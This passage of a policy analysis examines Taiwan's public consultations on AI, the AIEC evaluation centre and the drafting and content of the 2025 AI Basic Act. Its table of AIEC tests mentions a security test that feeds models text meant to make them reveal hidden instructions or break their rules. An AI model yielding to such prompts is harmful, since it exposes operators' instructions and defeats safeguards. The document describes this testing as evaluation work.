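| Government use of AI is trustworthy | 36% agree, 35% disagree | 48 |

The published English version has errors in the last two rows. It reverses the meaning of the statement about human work and gives the share who disagreed that government use of AI was trustworthy as only 5 percent. The Chinese version's figure of 35 percent must be right, because the statement is listed among the most divisive.

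Dhar's objection applies to the top of the table. Few people would oppose training for officials, and the statement does not specify who would provide it or how long it would last. The even split on trust is more informative, but only about 17 people voted on each side. Tang had told OpenAI that the ministry would invite only people who had first entered the Ideathon with a vision of life with AI in 2040, to get more thoughtful statements. Selecting voters this way may have achieved that, but it makes the percentages a poor guide to what Taiwanese people generally thought.

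### The workshops

MODA commissioned a research centre at National Chengchi University to run two workshops, in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. They drew 95 participants in total. The organisers used the online results, together with news and research, to choose six topics:

- the government's own use of AI;
- regulation and supervision;
- identifying AI-generated information;
- open data;
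- intellectual property; and
- the effects on education and human thinking.

Each day began with a short play. In one scene an employee enters a photo competition with an AI-generated picture, and a reviewer finds that parts of it came from other people's work. In another, a pupil writes face-altering software and a classmate uses it to make a picture of him crying. The participants then sat at six tables, one for each topic, and discussed benefits and risks in the first round and possible policies in the second.

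The Taipei participants recommended regular public hearings, official guidance on tracing the sources of AI content, and review committees inside companies. They also asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. The Tainan participants wanted compulsory identification codes on AI-generated works. Most Taipei groups saw no need for a separate AI category in competitions as long as entrants documented how they had used AI, while the Tainan participants favoured categories based on the share of AI in a work.

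The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* acknowledges the limits of these results. Most participants were volunteers from the Ideathon, and the rest were invited experts. More than 60 percent worked in digital technology or design, and over 87 percent were under 50. Some did not fully understand their assigned topic, so the contributions ranged from expert advice to guesswork. The organisers also said they could not guarantee any effect on policy, which depended on the responsible agencies. Yet the report calls the participants representative enough to provide a "legitimate foundation" for national governance. The caveats are more convincing than this claim, since 95 mostly young people interested in technology cannot speak for a country of 23 million.

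### Did the 2023 consultation change policy?

CIP expected the results to shape the Ideathon directly and to enter government policy within a year. The first policy they might have influenced was the cabinet's guidelines on civil servants' use of generative AI, which cover confidentiality, also the subject of a popular online statement. The workshops probably came too late to affect the guidelines. The NSTC's draft dated from July, and the cabinet approved the final text on 31 August, five days after the Taipei workshop and two days before the one in Tainan. MODA even exhibited locally run AI systems at the workshops as examples of how to comply with the guidelines, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. The online vote closed early enough to have influenced the final text, but the guidelines' coverage of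 confidentiality could equally come from the July draft or from common sense.

Tang made a different claim in April 2024, that the workshops had "co-created" constitutional documents for training TAIDE. The timing makes this possible, because the model's first public version came out that month. Tang had promised at the workshops to use the discussions to adjust the model. But the published recommendations concern hearings, labels and competitions, and offer few rules a chatbot could follow. The workshop report doesn't include a constitution either, so the claim needs more evidence, such as the document itself or a comparison of the model before and after training on it.

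### The citizens' assembly of March 2024

The ministry chose participants much more carefully for its next assembly, held online on 23 March 2024. It covered how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", the accuracy and reliability of information online. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event with Stanford University, using deliberative polling. In this method, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again.

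The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers selected people from these respondents to match the population by age, sex and region, and separately recruited some digital professionals. The event drew 447 people, who met in 44 groups.

This sample was better than the one in 2023 but still far from representative of Taiwan. Fewer than 1 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 88 percent of participants had a college degree or higher. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for the national figure of 53.6 percent. Weighting the results by age, sex and region could not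 remove these differences.

The discussion changed some opinions, mostly towards caution:

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must make users label AI content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| The government should impose large fines for AI misuse that harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
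| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the clearest sign that the discussion mattered. A simple opinion poll would have shown more than 80 percent support and missed the doubts many people had once they heard the arguments. Other answers were less useful as guidance for the government. About 85 percent said platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and about 86 percent said the government should, so most participants must have agreed with both.

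On 17 April, Tang presented the assembly's results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The assembly's participants wanted platforms to label AI content and its sources, suspend accounts that kept posting deceptive material, and mark AI images so people could trace their origin. The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google had introduced a disclosure tool for YouTube creators in March, and OpenAI had added origin data to its images, though its representative admitted that a screenshot removes it. Meta's representative objected that AI-made content is not necessarily harmful. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang told the companies that this was not a regulator's meeting.

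The assembly more plausibly influenced the anti-fraud act, which parliament passed in July 2024. The cabinet's bill barred fraudulent advertisements from online platforms and required a notice on advertisements that used AI-generated images of people. The ministry said these rules matched public expectations. The assembly supported labelling, but its questions concerned misinformation on large platforms in general. Tang later described the assembly as a response to fraudulent advertisements, which suggests a closer link to the law than the ministry's own list of topics does. The assembly probably strengthened the case for the bill's labelling rule, but the available evidence doesn't show that the cabinet included the rule because of it.

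### What AIEC does

AIEC opened on 6 December 2023 with representatives of TAIDE, Meta and Microsoft present, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). A policy committee designs the testing scheme, and a technical group reviews the tests. The publicly funded Industrial Technology Research Institute and National Institute of Cyber Security help with the work. MODA planned for private laboratories to do much of the testing later, using AIEC's tools.

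The centre has ten criteria:

- **Safety:** The system does not harm people, property or the environment when something fails.
- **Explainability:** People can understand why it gave a result.
- **Resilience:** It adapts to new conditions and needs.
- **Fairness:** It treats individuals and groups without discrimination.
- **Accuracy:** Its output is close to the correct result.
- **Transparency:** Users know enough about its purpose, data and design.
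- **Accountability:** Someone answers for what it does.
- **Reliability:** It keeps working well despite noise or unexpected input.
- **Privacy:** It protects personal information.
- **Security:** It withstands attacks and unauthorised use.

MODA's draft guidelines of March 2024 explain how to apply the tests. The guidelines are voluntary and cover five industries under the ministry, including telecommunications and internet services. Following the European Union's AI law, they divide systems into four levels of risk. They recommend testing high-risk language models, such as those that screen job applicants, but let developers decide whether to test models at the lower levels. Chatbots are in the "limited risk" class, so the developer of a popular general chatbot could skip the tests and still follow the guidelines.

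### How AIEC tests a language model

The developer gives AIEC access through an interface that lets the testing software send questions and receive answers automatically. It also supplies the model's settings, such as the one that controls how much its answers vary, so that AIEC tests the same configuration that the developer wants assessed. The first version of the software covered five of the ten criteria:

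| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Check whether the model uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Ask for the keywords of a short text, including one the model wrote itself, and see whether it copes with wrong or misplaced characters |
| Security | Enter text designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its rules |
| Privacy | Ask for personal data and check the answers for identity card, telephone and credit card numbers |
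| Fairness | Change one of 16 characteristics in a question, such as age, religion or pregnancy, and compare the answers |

As an example of the accuracy test, Tang told the companies that a model translating "please give me some potato" should use *malingshu* (馬鈴薯), the Taiwanese word for potato, rather than *tudou* (土豆), the mainland word, which in Taiwan usually means peanut. AIEC would share a sample of such questions with developers and keep the rest secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

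The tests are useful but narrow. The accuracy test measures vocabulary more than truth, so it might not have caught the error of the Academia Sinica model that gave 1 October as National Day in 2023. The privacy test looks for numbers in certain formats and could miss a home address or a medical history. In the fairness test, different answers are not always unfair, since a pregnant woman who asks about a medicine may need different advice from other people. The draft lets people help check the privacy and fairness results, which could catch some of these problems, but it sets no pass marks.

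### Did the public shape the tests?

The ministry presented its ten criteria in December 2023, more than three months before the citizens' assembly. Tang told the companies that MODA had combined criteria from the US standards agency NIST, the International Organization for Standardization, the EU and MITRE, an American research organisation. The draft guidelines also cite NIST and the EU law, along with two Taiwanese schemes for testing apps and connected devices, but they do not cite the 2023 consultation. Tang called the accuracy test "somewhat domestic", but its word lists came from official vocabulary and common usage, and the public did not vote on them.

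The assembly considered AIEC directly. Almost 88 percent of participants supported adding a test of information integrity, and their average support rose only slightly during the day, from 8.14 to 8.19 out of 10. The March draft has no such test. The ministry planned a meeting in late April to compare its tests with public expectations, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*. But at the meeting on 17 April, Tang presented the testing plan and the public's wishes as separate items, and the companies discussed labelling far more than the tests. The public could comment on AIEC's work, but there is no sign that its comments changed a criterion or test question.

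### Results, and the effect on developers

TAIDE was the first model in the pilot. In April 2024 Tang said its evaluation had begun and invited the international companies to join. MODA reported that the companies were positive about submitting their models. They risked little by saying so, and the ministry could test openly downloadable models without their permission.

According to the Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, AIEC tested 42 models in 2024, and TAIDE did better in traditional Chinese than Google's Gemma, another small model. This is a secondary account, and it contradicts the ministry's draft by describing full testing as mandatory for high-risk systems. TAIDE's result is plausible, though, given its training. The supporting rules were still unfinished. The Control Yuan found that on 30 September 2024 a cabinet-level meeting asked MODA to report its progress on the evaluation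 tools and a draft framework for classifying risk.

At least one private developer saw commercial value in testing. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* presents passing the test as a distinction for one of the first trustworthy traditional Chinese models in Taiwan. A local company that hopes to sell to government agencies or banks has more reason to want such a certificate than a large foreign company whose customers already know its products.

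The ministry's September 2026 ranking covered 188 models, more than four times as many as in 2024. It tested their knowledge of Taiwan, so a high rank does not show that a model is secure or protects privacy. The number of models is also weak evidence that voluntary testing changed what developers did, because the ministry can test a model without the developer's involvement. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer found a fault through AIEC, corrected it and passed a second test, but the 2024 comparison, APMIC's pass and the 2026 ranking include no such case.

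## Why did the promised AI law take until the end of 2025?

Taiwan's government promised a general AI bill by September 2023, but parliament did not pass the AI Basic Act until 23 December 2025. The NSTC, which was writing the bill, held it back in July 2023 because its minister feared that a law could hinder innovation. The NSTC published a draft a year later, and the cabinet then took another 13 months to change the ministry in charge and approve a bill. The act places its duties on the government and contains no penalties, so its effect depends largely on rules that ministries have until January 2028 to write.

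### What a basic act does

In Taiwan, a basic act sets out the principles for a policy area and directs the government to follow them. Other laws supply the details, such as licences, fines and rights to compensation. The Science and Technology Basic Act, for example, directs the government to work towards higher research spending every year until it reaches an "appropriate" share of the economy, but does not define that share.

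According to the legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), basic acts usually do not name a ministry in charge. They also do not override more specific laws. If a basic act favours sharing data and the Copyright Act forbids copying a particular text, the Copyright Act still applies.

Legislators had proposed AI laws before ChatGPT was released. Hsu Yu-jen and 20 colleagues introduced a bill for a basic act on AI development in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) followed with its own bill in September 2022, but neither became law.

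### The missed deadline of 2023

Action Plan 2.0 came with a promise of a bill by September 2023. Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan repeated the promise on 4 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan looking to propose a basic AI law in September* (2023). But on 18 July, NSTC minister Wu Tsung-tsong held off on the law over concerns that it might hinder innovation, DIGITIMES reported.

The council released its draft guidelines for civil servants at a news conference the same day. Wu said there that work on a draft law was under way and that agencies had to start planning both guidelines and laws, according to Pan (2023), in *NSTC releases draft AI rules for government staff*. Guidelines were easier because the cabinet could approve them without parliament and change them as the technology developed.

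September passed without a bill. Chuang and Ke's *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?* reports that in November the NSTC again announced plans to introduce one. By then time was short, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary term, and that term ended in January 2024.

Little is known about the text that the council was working on in 2023. In *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, MODA, the ministry that later took over the bill, dates the planning from 2024. This is hard to reconcile with what Wu and Cheng said in July 2023.

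### Was it right to wait?

A group of legal scholars published a complete draft in the month the deadline was missed. Chang Li-ching and colleagues (2023), in *臺灣人工智慧基本法制定之必要與倡議*, argued that AI was already causing invasions of privacy, discrimination, unfair competition and changes in employment. They added that Taiwan should not fall behind other advanced countries, which were writing rules.

Their draft had 24 articles and would have placed direct duties on developers and providers:

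- Before launching any AI product or service, they would have to submit technical documents to the responsible ministry and publish them, apart from trade secrets.
- If an assessment found a risk, they would also have to submit a plan for monitoring safety.
- For a high-risk system, the ministry would have to approve the plan in advance, and the provider would then report regularly.
- If an AI system seriously harmed people's lives, health, freedom or property, they would have to notify the ministry immediately.

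The scholars defined AI so broadly that it included software using statistics or optimisation to support decisions. A small company selling a program to plan delivery routes would have had to file and publish documents before its first sale, even though the program posed little danger. Wu's concern about innovation would have been reasonable if the council's text had looked like theirs.

The same concern is much less convincing for a law that binds only the government, which is what Taiwan eventually passed. Such a law could not by itself have delayed a company's product, and passing it earlier could have let ministries start sooner on their own rules.

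A better reason to wait was that international rules were still changing. The European Parliament did not approve the EU's AI Act until March 2024, and a Taiwanese law written before then might have needed early revision. The drawback of waiting was that the guidelines in place covered only certain users of AI, mainly civil servants and financial firms. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, had no comparable guidance.

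### The rival drafts of 2024

The opposition had a draft before the cabinet did. On 19 March 2024, six days after the European vote, legislators from the Kuomintang (KMT) presented it together with the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation. One of them, Ko Ju-chun, said Taiwan lagged severely in AI, according to the Taipei Times. Another, Hung Meng-kai, urged the cabinet to produce its own version as soon as possible.

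The NSTC published an 18-article draft on 15 July and invited comments for 60 days. By November it was competing with three drafts from legislators, according to Chuang, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025*:

- **A KMT draft** concentrated on personal data. Companies would have to collect no more than they needed and let people see and control the data held about them.
- **A joint KMT and TPP draft** put MODA in charge, required the monitoring of AI safety and the reporting of serious incidents, and gave environmental protection priority where AI threatened it.
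- **A draft from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP)** drew on documents from Singapore, Britain and South Korea and was close to the NSTC's text.

The joint draft was probably modeled on the scholars' 2023 proposal, since the two share several features, including the choice of MODA, the incident reports and the reference to Taiwan's environmental law.

The drafts disagreed less about values than about the harder choices of which duties to place on companies and which ministry should be responsible. In *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, Wang Chi-hsuan compared the NSTC's draft with the foundation's and found that the ethical principles in both were close to those of other major countries.

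### Why the cabinet took another year

Chang Chung-hsin writes that the NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on 22 October 2024, but Chuang's report the following month described the draft as still in legal processing and not yet submitted. Chang's account is later and more precise, so its date is probably right, but the bill was stalled either way. Chuang listed several causes of the delay: the council wanted to follow international standards, civil groups objected to some provisions, officials had to check for conflicts with existing laws, and nobody had settled whether the NSTC or MODA would oversee the law.

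On 26 February 2025 the cabinet moved the bill to MODA, reasoning that the law concerned national security and the management of high-risk AI, and that MODA already handled risk management and data governance. This was a sensible division of work, but the move came 15 months after the NSTC had announced its plans for the law, and a second ministry had to take over the text.

Parliament began holding hearings in April 2025, before the cabinet had approved a bill. In May, two committees held a joint meeting to discuss the legislators' own bills, with written comments from the cabinet. The cabinet approved its version on 28 August and sent it to parliament, nearly two years after the original deadline.

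### The dispute over the NSTC

The cabinet's bill named no authority in charge. The opposition KMT and TPP, which together had a majority, insisted on naming one and chose the NSTC. They adopted the provision over the objections of the DPP, which argued that basic laws traditionally do not name an authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

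The opposition had a practical reason for wanting the law to name an authority. Without one, each ministry could treat AI as another ministry's problem, and responsibility for the bill itself had already shifted. But the NSTC was an odd choice, because the cabinet had moved the bill away from it ten months earlier and the opposition parties had preferred MODA in their joint draft of 2024.

Responsibility is therefore split between the NSTC, which is the central authority and serves as secretariat to a new strategy committee, and MODA, which writes the risk framework and supplies the testing tools. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also observed that many of the critical operational tasks fall to MODA. Where existing law does not cover a question about AI, the ministry responsible for that field must still consult the NSTC, as the central authority, on how to apply the Act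 until new rules exist.

The text changed in other ways between the first draft and the final vote. The table combines the Act with summaries from two notes by the international law firm K&L Gates, *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024) and *New Development* (2025).

| Subject | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Cabinet bill, August 2025 | Act, December 2025 |
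|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in charge | None | None, but MODA coordinates the detailed rules | NSTC |
| Harmful uses of AI | The government should prevent them | MODA must make rules to restrict or ban them | Ministries must restrict or ban them under the law |
| Research and liability | Liability rules do not apply before the AI is in use | The exemption does not cover real-world tests | Same as the cabinet bill |

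The change on research matters most to the public. Under the 2024 draft, a company testing a driverless bus on an ordinary street could have argued that the bus was still a research project, so the special liability rules did not apply. The Act rules out this argument, but the government has not yet written the liability rules.

### What the Act requires

The Act came into force on 14 January 2026 and has 20 articles. Its official text gives the government seven principles to follow when it promotes AI:

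1. **Sustainable development and well-being:** Consider social fairness and the environment, and help people adapt through education and training.
2. **Human autonomy:** Respect human rights and allow people to supervise AI.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** Protect personal data, collect as little as possible and open up data that is not sensitive.
4. **Security and safety:** Guard systems against attacks and keep them robust.
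5. **Transparency and explainability:** Disclose or label AI output where appropriate.
6. **Fairness and non-discrimination:** Avoid bias as far as possible.
7. **Accountability:** Make sure that someone takes responsibility.

More specifically, the law requires the government to fund AI policy within its means, publish regular reports on the results, improve the supply of training data and help people who lose their jobs because of AI find new ones. The government must also decide who is liable when high-risk AI causes harm, and set up a system of remedies, compensation or insurance. Agencies that use AI must assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls.

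If a company sells hospitals a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, the health ministry may classify it as high-risk after consulting MODA. The product must then carry clear warnings, and the government must decide whether the company, the hospital or the doctor is responsible for a missed tumour. The Act sets no fine for leaving out the warnings, so any punishment would have to come from another law, such as the rules on medical devices.

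Legislators also added an article on conflicts between laws. It directs the government to favour new technologies and services when rules clash, as long as the result respects the seven principles, and to "provide fair use" for AI development. Chang Chung-hsin objects that only parliament and the courts can decide what counts as fair use of a copyrighted work. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat the article as permission to train a model on other people's books. Some legislators had wanted to make intellectual property protection a separate principle, but the final list leaves it out.

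### Does it matter that the Act has no penalties?

Focus Taiwan noted on the day of the vote that the Act did not specify how to enforce its principles. Taiwan's approach resembles that of Japan, Britain and Singapore, which have relied mainly on principles and guidance, while the EU and South Korea chose laws with penalties.

Chang considers the missing penalties less serious than the missing rights. If an agency's software wrongly rejects a woman's application for a housing subsidy, the Act requires the agency to have assessed the risk, but it does not entitle her to see the assessment, receive an explanation or have a person reconsider the decision. She would have to rely on the ordinary procedures for challenging the government. A reader's article in the Liberty Times (2026) similarly called on the government to turn the division of work between ministries into procedures the public can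 understand for assigning responsibility and providing remedies.

The Act's defenders reply that a basic act is only the first step. Tseng, in *AI Basic Act*, a lawyer's overview of the law, accepts that it mainly sets principles but says it lays the groundwork for later legislation. Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* presents the law as an example for other countries. This defence has some merit, because the Act gives the government two years to change conflicting laws and fill gaps. Ministries that know medicine or banking can also write more precise rules than a single general law could. But the government faces no consequence if it misses the deadline, and its delays with this law are a reason to doubt that it will act on time. Chang's criticism is stronger for now, because people affected by AI decisions gained no new right they could use in the meantime.

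### What the government has done since

In May 2026, Premier Cho Jung-tai set a timetable. Agencies had to complete risk assessments of their own AI use by July and set up internal controls within a year, according to Focus Taiwan. Ministries have until January 2028 to write rules and industry guidelines for their fields.

The national AI strategy committee, which the premier chairs, held its first meeting on 23 June. Parliament had required the committee over the objections of the cabinet, which argued that existing meetings between ministries were enough. CNA reported that at the meeting the premier set out a plan for "sovereign AI" based on Taiwanese data and democratic values, with the first demonstration projects in education, medicine, finance and justice. This agenda was closer to industrial policy than to supervising risk.

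MODA issued its risk classification framework on 7 July, and it took effect at once. According to CNA, the framework has 20 subcategories in three groups. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions could raise problems in each group:

- **Faults in the technical design:** The chatbot gives wrong figures because its training data is out of date.
- **Problems in operation and in how people use the system:** An official copies an answer into a letter without checking it.
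- **Effects on society and the environment:** Older people who cannot use the chatbot find it harder to get help.

These groups describe where a risk comes from, unlike the EU law's four levels of risk. The framework gives ministries a common checklist, but each ministry still has to decide which uses in its field need strict rules.

MODA also published assessments of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender, which parliament had requested in a resolution passed with the Act. Experts placed deepfakes among the top three risks in all three reports and recommended giving them priority, according to CNA.

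It is unclear whether agencies met the July deadline for their own risk assessments. The Act does not require them to publish the results, and MODA's three reports are no substitute because they examined AI's effects on society. The final framework for identifying risks came out in the same month as the deadline, leaving agencies at most a little over three weeks to use it. Agencies that finished earlier had to work without it and may need to repeat part of the assessment.

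Progress on data has been slow too. In July 2025, MODA published a draft law on data sharing that would help the government meet its duty under the Act to open up its data. In early 2026, Chang Chung-hsin described the draft as still under discussion in the cabinet. Chang warned that it covered data agencies had obtained from others, which could include copyrighted works. Unless the cabinet narrows the draft's scope, agencies could release text they have no right to share.
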